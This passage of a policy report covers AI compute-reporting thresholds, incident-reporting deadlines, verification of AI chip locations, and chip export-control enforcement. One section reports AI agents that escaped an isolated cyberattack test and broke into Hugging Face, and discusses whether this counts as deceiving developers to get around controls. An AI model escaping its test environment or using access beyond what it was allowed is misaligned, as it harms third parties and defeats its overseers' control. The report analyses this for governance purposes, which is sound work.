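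A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report consists of the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and a statement of whether the event involved internal use of a model. Because both deadlines run from discovery, a company with poor monitoring could take months to notice an incident and still report it on time.

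The law gives no official the right to inspect a data centre or check a compute total. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report for up to $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue limit. The law also protects certain employees who report violations, which gives the state a possible source of information besides the company. Outsiders would have trouble assessing how well these measures work. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests and that the state's summary reports begin only in 2027.

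The California Legislature appears to have recognised the weakness of self-measurement. Each year, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. In doing so, it must consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, and whether the developer could know this before training.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 figure. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The deadline is shorter than California's, but in both states the developer first has to find the incident. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first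 in the country to require outside safety auditors.

### How quickly a training run can pass the threshold

The two-week European deadline is shorter than the deadlines for nuclear inventory reports, but large clusters can reach a computing threshold quickly. The time this takes is the number of operations divided by N × H × U, where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the fraction of that peak achieved. The times below assume chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s working at 40% of it.

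| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 20,700 | 14 days | 140 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days |

Any cluster with more than about 20,700 H100s could perform all 10^25 operations within the notice period. Newer chips and lower-precision arithmetic shorten the time further. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, but an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. At the same utilisation, 10,000 H100s using only 8-bit arithmetic would pass the European threshold in about two weeks instead of four.

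Suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and has two weeks to give notice after the total passes 10^25 FLOP. The run crosses that threshold after 2.9 days and ends after 8.7 days. The notice is due on day 17, more than a week after the run ends. By then the developer could have copied the finished model to other sites, and inspectors would have to reconstruct the job from whatever records the developer kept.

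With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 87 days. It would cross the threshold on day 29, and the notice would be due on day 43, halfway through the run. A regulator would then have six weeks to react before the run ended, whereas the same deadline leaves no time to react to the faster run.

The guidelines avoid most of this problem by starting the reporting period when the provider makes its estimate, but they do not specify how long before the run it must do so. If the provider made the estimate the day before starting the 100,000-chip run, the notice could still arrive after the run ended. A deadline of, say, 30 days before the start would remove the dependence on cluster size.

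Notice before a run lets a regulator ask questions while the developer can still change its plans. Inspectors can also check that logs are working and record which chips the run will use. Kolt and colleagues think developers should tell governments about upcoming runs as well as current ones.

However, an advance notice is a forecast. Developers cancel runs, extend them or restart them after a failure, so some notices would describe jobs that never happen as planned. A later report can give the actual total and dates. The two are more useful together, because an unexplained difference between them would be a reason to look at the records. For example, if the developer announced 2 × 10^25 FLOP but its chips were busy long enough to perform 5 × 10^25, an inspector could ask what the extra chip time was used for.

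### What a training total leaves out

Developers often improve models after the main training run, for example by rewarding good answers in repeated trials. The European and Californian compute totals include this later work if the original developer does it. If another company modifies the model, the European Commission generally treats that company as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could therefore add almost 10^25 FLOP, or nearly 29 days of training on 10,000 H100s, without becoming a provider.

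The guidelines also exclude several kinds of compute that can make a model better. Providers need not count failed experiments, exploratory research or the training of separate models that score the main model's answers. They also need not count the training of a "parent" model that a smaller model learns from, a method called distillation. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent and 5 × 10^24 to train the smaller model. The parent would be over the threshold, but the smaller model might not be, even if it kept much of the parent's ability. Providers do have to count the compute used to generate private training data, including data they discard.

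The compute used to answer questions is a larger omission. Many recent models work better when they generate long chains of intermediate reasoning or when several copies work on a task together. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. Writing ten million tokens to work on a hard problem therefore takes roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, none of which counts toward the training total unless the developer later trains on the output. In a year of answering questions, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twelve times the European threshold, without triggering a notice.

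A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training methods become more efficient. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^25 in two years and 5 × 10^24 in three, which is below the European threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to identify the few leading developers should rise as they use more compute, while one meant to find every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as training becomes more efficient. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission accepts that the level of these capabilities will rise. The California Legislature focused on the leading developers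 to avoid burdening smaller companies, but acknowledged that smaller developers' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

### Why regulators still start with compute

Most of these objections show that a compute total is a poor measure of danger, but they are weaker as objections to using it to decide which models deserve a closer look. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but considers it the most suitable basis for now. Training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, and a provider can estimate it before training, when there is no model yet to run safety tests on.

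The European rules also let a provider argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, and let the Commission apply the stricter rules to a model below it. The Commission's power covers some cases of distillation and efficient training, provided that someone notices what the model can do. A developer that splits its work into smaller jobs to stay under the threshold would be harder to catch, since the regulator might receive no notice.

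Compute is also easier to verify than the result of an ability test, because someone other than the developer may have the figures. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud companies already record how much hardware each customer uses, at least for billing. They think these companies could probably distinguish large training jobs from other work and calculate the total compute used without reading the customer's code or data. An inspector could then check the European notice against a second record instead of relying on the developer's word.

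The comparison would be least independent for several leading developers, which run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a large cloud company. Heim and colleagues want the rules to apply to internal providers as well, so that a developer cannot avoid them by claiming not to be a customer. But a record from another department of the same company, or from a close business partner, is weaker evidence than one from an unrelated supplier. Checking it would require chip counts or measurements that the developer does not control.

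### What the Hugging Face attack showed about self-reporting

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, but AI agents running on these models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and coverage by Fortune, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without yet knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI found on 20 July that they were probably its own.

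Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Tuesday, 21 July. The victim was the first company to detect the intrusion. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done about nine days after the attack began and made it public one day later. A shorter reporting deadline would therefore have saved at most a day, because OpenAI was unaware of its agents' actions for most of the delay.

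The statement would have met California's 15-day limit and New York's future 72-hour limit if either had applied and if OpenAI had sent the same information to the state. It is unclear whether California's limit applied. California's law counts an incident as critical if it involves death or injury, or harm from a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that uses deception against its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. Only the deception category seems to fit. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exclusion for such tests may not apply, but a lawyer could dispute whether escaping from the test environment was deceptive.

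Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report "near misses" as well as actual harm. This would cover more events like this one, and might alert regulators to an earlier failed escape. It would also produce more reports about events that turn out not to matter.

European officials may have had no advance warning either. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Act already required providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the Commission could not impose fines until August.

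California sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before they reached Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. No court has tested the allegations yet. The figure of 80 alone does not show how many incidents OpenAI found or reported on its own.

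California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's law against unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both grounds are older and broader than the state's AI reporting law, so the state could sue without first showing that OpenAI had missed a reporting deadline. Even so, it did not sue until four months after the attack.

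The case tests incident reporting rather than compute thresholds. The amount of computing used in training did not trigger the disclosure, and a notice sent when OpenAI trained the models would not have revealed that they later escaped during a test. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips for a training run that crosses a compute threshold, so it is also more likely to know that it has crossed one than to know immediately what an agent has done. But Hugging Face could detect an attack on its own systems, whereas a secret training run has no victim who could notice and report it.

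## How can a chip's location be checked after it is installed?

Inspectors can check a chip's location remotely, by measuring how quickly it answers a signal, or on site, with serial numbers, seals and cameras. The remote check costs less and can run every day, but it works only while the chip is switched on and connected to a network. Inspectors need these checks because a notice about a large training run does not show where the chips are, and an owner who has quietly sold some of them is unlikely to report it.

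Satellite positioning is unreliable for this purpose because the owner controls the signals that reach the chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an experiment in which researchers faked GPS signals for about $200. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that the signals also often fail to get through a data centre's walls. Methods based on phone masts or Wi-Fi can be precise to within a few hundred metres, but a skilled owner can deceive them too. IAPS therefore favours measuring network delay, which is much less precise but harder to fake.

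### How delay limits distance

The inspector needs a trusted "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back. The server checks that the signature came from that chip's key and records how long the exchange took. Because no signal travels faster than light, this time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

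Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal takes R milliseconds to reach the chip and return, it covers the distance twice, so the chip can be at most about 150R km away, or about 100R km if the signal travelled only through fibre.

Suppose an owner may keep its chips in Singapore but may not send them to China. A server in Singapore sends a challenge to one of the chips and receives a valid reply after 4 ms. The chip must be within 600 km if the signals travelled at the speed of light, or within about 400 km if they travelled through fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 ms at the speed of light and 26 ms through fibre. The chip was therefore not in Shenzhen when it signed the challenge.

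The same reply does not prove that the chip was in Singapore, because Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away, well within the limit. A second server, in Malaysia, would narrow the possible area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance of both servers, but that area might still cross the border. An approximate location is often good enough for export controls. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald uses a similar example, where the purpose is to rule out that a chip meant for Malaysia is much farther away.

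### Why a chip can seem farther away but not nearer

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because the chip must receive the random number before signing it. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close, while a slow one proves very little. If a reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be up to 4,500 km away, so it could be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore behind a congested network.

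The choice between the two speeds matters for replies that are neither fast nor slow. If a reply takes 20 ms, the chip could be up to 2,000 km away through fibre, or 3,000 km away at the speed of light. An inspector could rule out Shenzhen by assuming fibre, but not if the signal might have used a faster radio or satellite link. Using the speed of light is safer because no equipment can beat it, but it requires quicker replies, so a larger number of honest owners would fail. From experiments with real signal times, IAPS estimated that chips close enough to pass might fail this stricter test in more than half of cases.

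Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, which adds to the delay. In an example from IAPS, data travels from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km in a straight line. It might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and cover 11,050 km. The chip's own processing also adds to the delay. If signing takes 1 ms and the inspector does not subtract it, the calculated maximum distance grows by 150 km.

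More precise methods compare the delay with what is usual on similar routes. According to IAPS, the best of them have a median error below 10 km where landmark servers are dense. However, researchers developed most of these methods to check where cloud companies keep customers' data, and assumed that these companies wanted to save money and would not spend heavily on cheating. An owner with a private fibre link could return replies faster than the usual internet delay and make a chip appear closer than it is, though the speed-of-light limit would still hold.

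Placing servers near the data centres would reduce false failures. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the software on the chips. They also report that a rudimentary version already works on H100s, but they give no error rate. The physics behind the method is reliable, but there is little public evidence about how often the whole system would wrongly fail an honest owner.

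### What the secret key proves

A signal check locates the device that signed the challenge, which is certain to be the chip only if no other device has its key. If someone copies the key to a device in Singapore, that device can answer every challenge on time while the chip runs in Shenzhen.

Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with laboratory equipment and physical access might extract the keys in current Nvidia chips. Nvidia designed the features that protect these keys mainly to keep customers' data private, and did not design them to withstand advanced physical attacks. Landmark servers also need protection, because an attacker who controls one could falsify its measurements.

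How secure a location check must be depends on who owns the chip. IAPS distinguishes owners who spend little on cheating and fear being caught, owners who would spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and owners who do not mind being discovered. Basic security may be enough for a domestic company with a reputation to lose. A government prepared to break a treaty openly belongs in the last group, and IAPS thinks checking such an owner would require provably secure hardware or software.

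### Using a chip's physical fingerprint instead

Chips of the same model differ slightly because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. Tee and Happel propose using these differences in place of a key. The manufacturer would test each chip before selling it and record the results. Later, a server would have the chip repeat the test and would compare the new results with the record.

The test makes the chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the details of the race, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. If the server never uses the same seed twice, an owner can't reuse a saved answer after moving the chip.

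Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud service and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. Using a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). When they took the better match from two runs, accuracy was 100% (interval 98.5% to 100%).

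Tee and Happel showed that fingerprints can distinguish 24 chips, but a large data centre has tens of thousands. They did not show that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or travel, or that an owner couldn't simulate a chip well enough to forge its answers.

The timing may be an even bigger problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a round trip through fibre between Singapore and Shenzhen takes 26 ms. An owner who ran the test about 1% faster could hide that entire delay. A fingerprint test for location would need to be much shorter or have an extremely predictable running time.

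Recording enough fingerprints also takes time. A daily check over five years would use about 1,826 seeds. If each seed needed eight recorded runs, as in the experiment, the manufacturer would spend almost 12 hours testing each chip before selling it. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours.

*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) describes a different kind of fingerprint, based on how long each processing unit in a chip takes to reach a shared area of memory. The two Nvidia L40s tested had almost the same average, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the differences between individual units formed a distinct pattern on each chip. A program told the two chips apart every time, even after the researchers removed the difference in averages. Two chips are too few to estimate an error rate for a large fleet. Since the pattern is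 fixed, an owner might also be able to record and replay it.

Some fingerprints identify only a chip's model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes small rounding differences that vary between models but are identical on every chip of the same model. They could show that an owner had substituted a cheaper model, but not that one H100 had replaced another.

### When to send a challenge

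If chips are checked at fixed intervals, a missing chip can go unnoticed for up to one interval. If the server challenges every chip on Monday and the owner removes one on Tuesday, the inspector won't find out until the following Monday. By then the chip could be running in another country. Daily checks shorten the gap to a day, and random timing makes the checks harder to plan around. Weekly checks of 10,000 chips would produce 520,000 replies a year, which software could process automatically.

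A location check can also follow a reported move. In the earlier example of an operator that moved 2,000 chips to a second site, a landmark server near the new site could confirm that all 2,000 had arrived and were running. The server near the original site could then check the 8,000 that should have stayed. If the inspector trusted the keys, these checks would replace a visit to each site. They would not help with chips that the owner had moved without reporting the move.

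For those, a missed reply can be the trigger. This does not depend on the owner's honesty, because the inspector's own server detects the missing reply. But the server can detect it only if it sends challenges regularly, so the arrangement is partly periodic and partly event-triggered. Software checks every chip on a schedule, and people investigate only when something goes wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this combination, with video or on-site inspections after an anomaly.

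Other changes can also act as triggers. IAPS suggests looking for chips that report an impossible location, such as the middle of an ocean, and for sudden changes in how long a chip takes to reply. If a chip's replies have taken 4 ms for months and then start taking 30 ms, the chip may have moved, or its data centre may have changed its internet connection. When thousands of chips in the same building slow down together, a network change is the more likely explanation, although the inspector can't rule out that the owner moved them all.

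### What silence can mean

A chip may miss a reply for an innocent reason, such as a hardware failure, a network outage, or the owner switching off the server for repairs. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method also cannot locate chips in transit or storage, since chips cannot reply until someone installs them. This is a serious gap, because a smuggler can divert a chip before it sends its first reply.

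A chip that stops replying to location checks may still be in use and may not have moved. An owner can disconnect a cluster from the internet and keep training a model on it. The inspector would then get no replies, just as if someone had shipped the chips abroad.

When a chip stops reporting, the pattern of missing reports can suggest why. A power cut usually affects a whole building and ends within hours, while a broken chip stops reporting alone and does not resume. A chip that someone has removed from its server and sold shows the same pattern as a broken one, but the owner of a broken chip still has it. An inspector can therefore ask to see the chip, or require the owner to keep failed chips until someone has checked their serial numbers.

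Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre that found a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to ordinary faults. If inspectors accepted every claim of a broken chip without asking for the chip, the owner could divert a few dozen a year without an unusual number of missed replies, but diverting 2,000 this way would be much more conspicuous.

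As with the broken seal in the earlier example, finding the chips in place again does not show what happened in the meantime. If 500 chips stop replying for ten days and then answer from Singapore within 4 ms, the inspector would still need logs or camera recordings to learn where they were and what they computed during those ten days.

### Counts, seals, enclosures and cameras

The most direct physical check is to compare a sample of the chips' serial numbers with the owner's records. Export licences list what a company has shipped over time, not what is at a site now, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that owners keep inventory logs, as the United States already requires of some approved foreign data centres.

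An inspector also has to check that the labels belong to the equipment. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had shown inspectors non-working servers with copied labels. Switching on a chip and having it sign a challenge would be stronger evidence than reading its label, but would take longer. A count can reveal that a chip is missing, but only at the next visit, and it usually can't show when the chip left.

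Tamper-evident seals help keep a chip count reliable by showing whether anyone has opened a server since the count. With a simple seal, inspectors learn of an opening only at their next visit. An electronic seal can record when it happened and, if connected to a network, send an alert immediately. Ordinary repairs would set off some of these alerts. At the replacement rate above, technicians in a data centre with 10,000 chips would open a server almost once a week just to replace chips.

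A sealed enclosure around each server would protect it more closely than a seal on the door of the room. Ansari describes tamper-proof enclosures that also contain a separate security processor, which monitors the data going to and from the AI chip. Engineers could combine an enclosure with the signal check by designing the enclosure to erase the chip's key when someone breaks in. The chip would then fail to answer the next challenge, so the inspector could discover the damage without waiting for a visit.

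Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, rather than make it impossible. This standard is easier to meet than the provable security that IAPS wants against openly hostile owners. But evidence of tampering is useful only if it leads to a response. The risk of detection may deter a company that could lose its export licence, whereas a government that has decided to leave an agreement may not care if inspectors find out, as the North Korean case illustrates.

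Cameras can show a chip being moved as it happens if a person or software monitors the live feed. If inspectors review the recordings later, they learn of the move late but can still see when it took place. The main risk is faked footage, especially now that AI can generate convincing video in real time. To guard against this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving cameras their own signing keys and placing each one in view of another. During a live tour, the inspector can also ask staff to hold up a code or open a rack chosen on the spot.

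The same paper describes a laser curtain, a system from nuclear safeguards that uses cameras and laser scanners to create a boundary around guarded items. An intruder would have to deceive both the cameras and the scanners, which detect movement across the boundary. The system could report that someone had removed a server from a storage room, but it would be less useful in a room where technicians often come and go.

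An inspector could check chips without visiting them by asking the owner to send some in. Avellar and Grunewald propose choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline makes it difficult to retrieve a chip from another country in time. However, this method checks only the chosen chips, and the embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

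| Method | When an inspector would learn of a move |
|---|---|
| Serial-number count | At the next visit |
| Simple tamper-evident seal | At the next visit |
| Electronic seal or enclosure with a network link | Immediately, if the link works and someone has to break the seal to move the chip |
| Camera with live review | When it happens |
| Camera with recorded footage | When someone reviews the recording |
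| Laser curtain | When something crosses the boundary |
| Signal-delay check | At the next challenge, although a missed reply does not prove a move |
| Random return request | After the deadline, and only for the chosen chips |

No method in the table is both immediate and conclusive. An electronic seal sends an alert quickly, but a repair may have triggered it. Inspectors can establish whether a chip is present by counting, but the count may come months later. Using the quick methods to decide when to count would save inspectors many unnecessary visits.

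### How Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence estimates location

The most widely used system of this kind is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring data-centre chips that Nvidia made generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine. According to Nvidia, the agent collects information such as power use, temperature and faults and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent can read this information but can't change the machine's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can inspect it.

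Reuters reported in December 2025 that the service would estimate location from the time a machine takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed. The Decoder, also citing Reuters, describes the expected accuracy as comparable to that of other internet-based location services. That description is loose and gives no error rate. Such accuracy may be enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen in ordinary conditions, but it does not show how reliable the estimate would be if an owner tried to falsify it.

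Fleet Intelligence also checks whether a chip is genuine. The chip produces evidence about its software and configuration and signs it with a key that Nvidia can trace to its own certificates. An Nvidia service compares this evidence with expected values and returns a pass or fail. The checks run daily or on demand. They work on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. A pass confirms a chip's identity and condition but not, by itself, its location.

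It therefore matters whether the signature covers the measurements used to estimate location. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), relaying The Register, reports that the chip's certificate signs the whole package of measurements, including network delay, and that inspectors can compare the result with the site on the export licence. Nvidia's May description mentions signatures only for evidence about the chip's software and configuration. Even a valid signature on a delay measurement would not guarantee that the software had measured the delay correctly. In the landmark design, the inspector's server measures the time itself, so the inspector does not have to trust the owner's machine.

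Customers can sort their machines into "compute zones" for different sites, so some of the locations on their screens are not measurements. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, machines start as unassigned and the customer creates the groups. A label reading "Singapore" could therefore be the owner's declaration, and an inspector would have to compare it with the delay estimate.

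Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses its Fleet Intelligence service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In November 2026 Nvidia made the service compulsory for specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States. It already covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits, and that the number of chips covered does not show how well the service detects diversion.

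### Security, privacy and feasibility

Location checks became controversial when members of the US Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require them for exported AI chips. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that any tracking feature would give hackers a new target and could reveal where sensitive data centres are. Nvidia has objected to anything that would let an outsider access or disable its chips. When it announced its own service, Nvidia stressed that the service was optional and that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

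*The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill does not require a kill switch or any other mechanism that could reduce a chip's performance. IAPS adds that an owner would use the check to prove a claim about its own chips, and that regulators could not use it to monitor those chips at will. These replies address the fear of remote control better than the fear of a data leak, because someone still has to store the locations and protect them. An inspector could reduce the harm from a leak by recording only that a chip had passed, not its estimated position.

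The privacy risk also depends on what else the system collects. A challenge alone reveals a chip's identity, the delay and that the chip is running. Fleet Intelligence collects power use and other measurements that could reveal how busy a company's machines are. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that without clear limits on access, such mechanisms could expose trade secrets or help governments expand surveillance. An inspector checking compliance with a location rule would not need most of the information that a data-centre manager wants.

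Hoefer also considered real-time tracking infeasible at scale. This objection is weaker now that a manufacturer has put its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software on many chips. But the software's spread doesn't resolve his related concern that skilled smugglers will evade the checks while honest companies pay for them and deal with false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald accept that owners can evade every method they describe, but think a check is still worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive. Copying the keys from thousands of chips would be harder than copying one, and a registry of chips and their sites would make the substitution harder to hide.

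Some data centres are deliberately disconnected from the internet, so they can't answer a remote challenge. CAIS Action Fund notes that the bill would allow periodic on-site audits for them. This would let them comply, but inspectors would check them less often than they could remotely. If many owners chose audits, the cost of inspection would rise again.

Honest owners could also benefit from the checks. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might not need to extend export restrictions to more countries if buyers there could prove they still had their chips. The value of that proof would depend on how much the exporting government trusted the keys and the people running the servers.

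Hoefer also raises a problem that better hardware would not solve, which is that a chip's reply time does not show who is using it or for what. A chip in Singapore would reply in 4 ms whether it was serving an American company's customers or was part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with links to China.

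## What has the enforcement of chip export controls shown about reports and site checks?

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of event-triggered location checks for AI chips. A buyer states who will own the chips and where they will run, and officials look more closely when a licence condition, a tip or an unusual pattern of sales prompts them to. The results so far are mixed. In the most prominent current investigation, the US government detected suspicious activity through its own monitoring, but two years later nobody has publicly established where all the chips went.

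### How a suspicion leads to a site visit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and for which buyers. It can check whether a buyer is following the rules by making an end-use check, a visit to see whether the company is a real business and has the goods it is supposed to have. A visit before BIS grants a licence can stop a shipment, but one made after delivery, called a post-shipment verification, can only establish what has happened to the chips.

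Sellers also check their customers. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to find out how its chips were reaching China, and Nvidia pressed the server makers Dell and Super Micro to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up in China*. Nvidia later cut its list of authorised customers in Asia, sent out field inspectors and called customers to check that their businesses were genuine, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, which cites another report.

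The nuclear system starts from a verified inventory, but an export licence only records what a seller may ship, so an inspector who arrives after a tip may have no earlier count to compare with what is in the building. BIS also depends on local governments when it works abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that American leverage is limited once both the chips and their users are in China. The warning concerns a policy of licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 there, which some researchers estimated would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million chips. The paper expects the policy's success to depend more on whether anyone can credibly audit the conditions than on how strict they are.

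### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarises a timeline of the investigation that the Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. Commerce opened the case in 2024 after its monitoring systems detected signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited the company and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

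The visit took place between five and 18 months after the case opened, depending on when in 2024 that was. Anyone who wanted to move chips could have done so in that time. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe*. The Commerce and Justice departments credited the investigation to excellent work by their leaders.

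Nvidia's own inspectors had trouble checking equipment that was still in boxes. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the chips usually arrive inside computers, which often stay boxed for weeks or months before anyone sets them up. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports his testimony that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's staff inspect every box. Huang said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped sales to Megaspeed.

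A site check is much more reliable when the inspector chooses which boxes to open. If 90 of the 900 boxes in a warehouse are empty, an inspector who opens 20 at random has about an 88% chance of finding at least one empty box. If the owner picks the 20, the inspector may find none. Remote location checks also don't work on boxed chips, so until the owner installs them, the only real safeguard is an inspector who is allowed to open any box.

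In 2026, Indonesian police searched Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks but no AI chips, according to a Straits Times report relayed by Anews' *Indonesia raided Megaspeed subsidiary before Nvidia fiasco* (2026). The racks looked unused, which suggests they never held chips. The newspaper's source, an anonymous Indonesian official, alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had gone to Indonesia and then on to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks are good evidence that the chips were not at that site, but the account of where they went depends on that one official.

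After months of work, Malaysian officials had not established whether Speedmatrix, another Megaspeed subsidiary, re-exported the servers it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for exporting advanced American AI chips, but a smuggler who never applies leaves no application for officials to check. A verified count of the chips at Speedmatrix's data centres would answer much of the question of whether any were re-exported, at least for chips that should be there now.

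Investigators had no inventory of Megaspeed's chips when they began searching for them. On 12 November 2026, the company said it had hired an American law firm to count all its AI chips. It also said it had cooperated with BIS, but it did not disclose how many chips it owned, what the inspectors had examined, or whether they had found violations. A count by a firm that Megaspeed pays would be more credible if BIS could repeat part of it.

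Bloomberg journalists made what may be the most concrete discovery when they found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte, which made the servers, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, which it did not name, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A manufacturer's shipping records can therefore link a smuggled server to its first buyer once someone has found the server.

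None of this proves that Megaspeed broke the law. The departments announced no charges against the company in their statement, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China but was still investigating.

### The 917 servers in Singapore

In a second case, Singaporean prosecutors say that two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bought 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were connected with criminal activity by Aperia. They have charged a director of Superphi with one offence for each transaction, and the wider case now involves five people and six companies.

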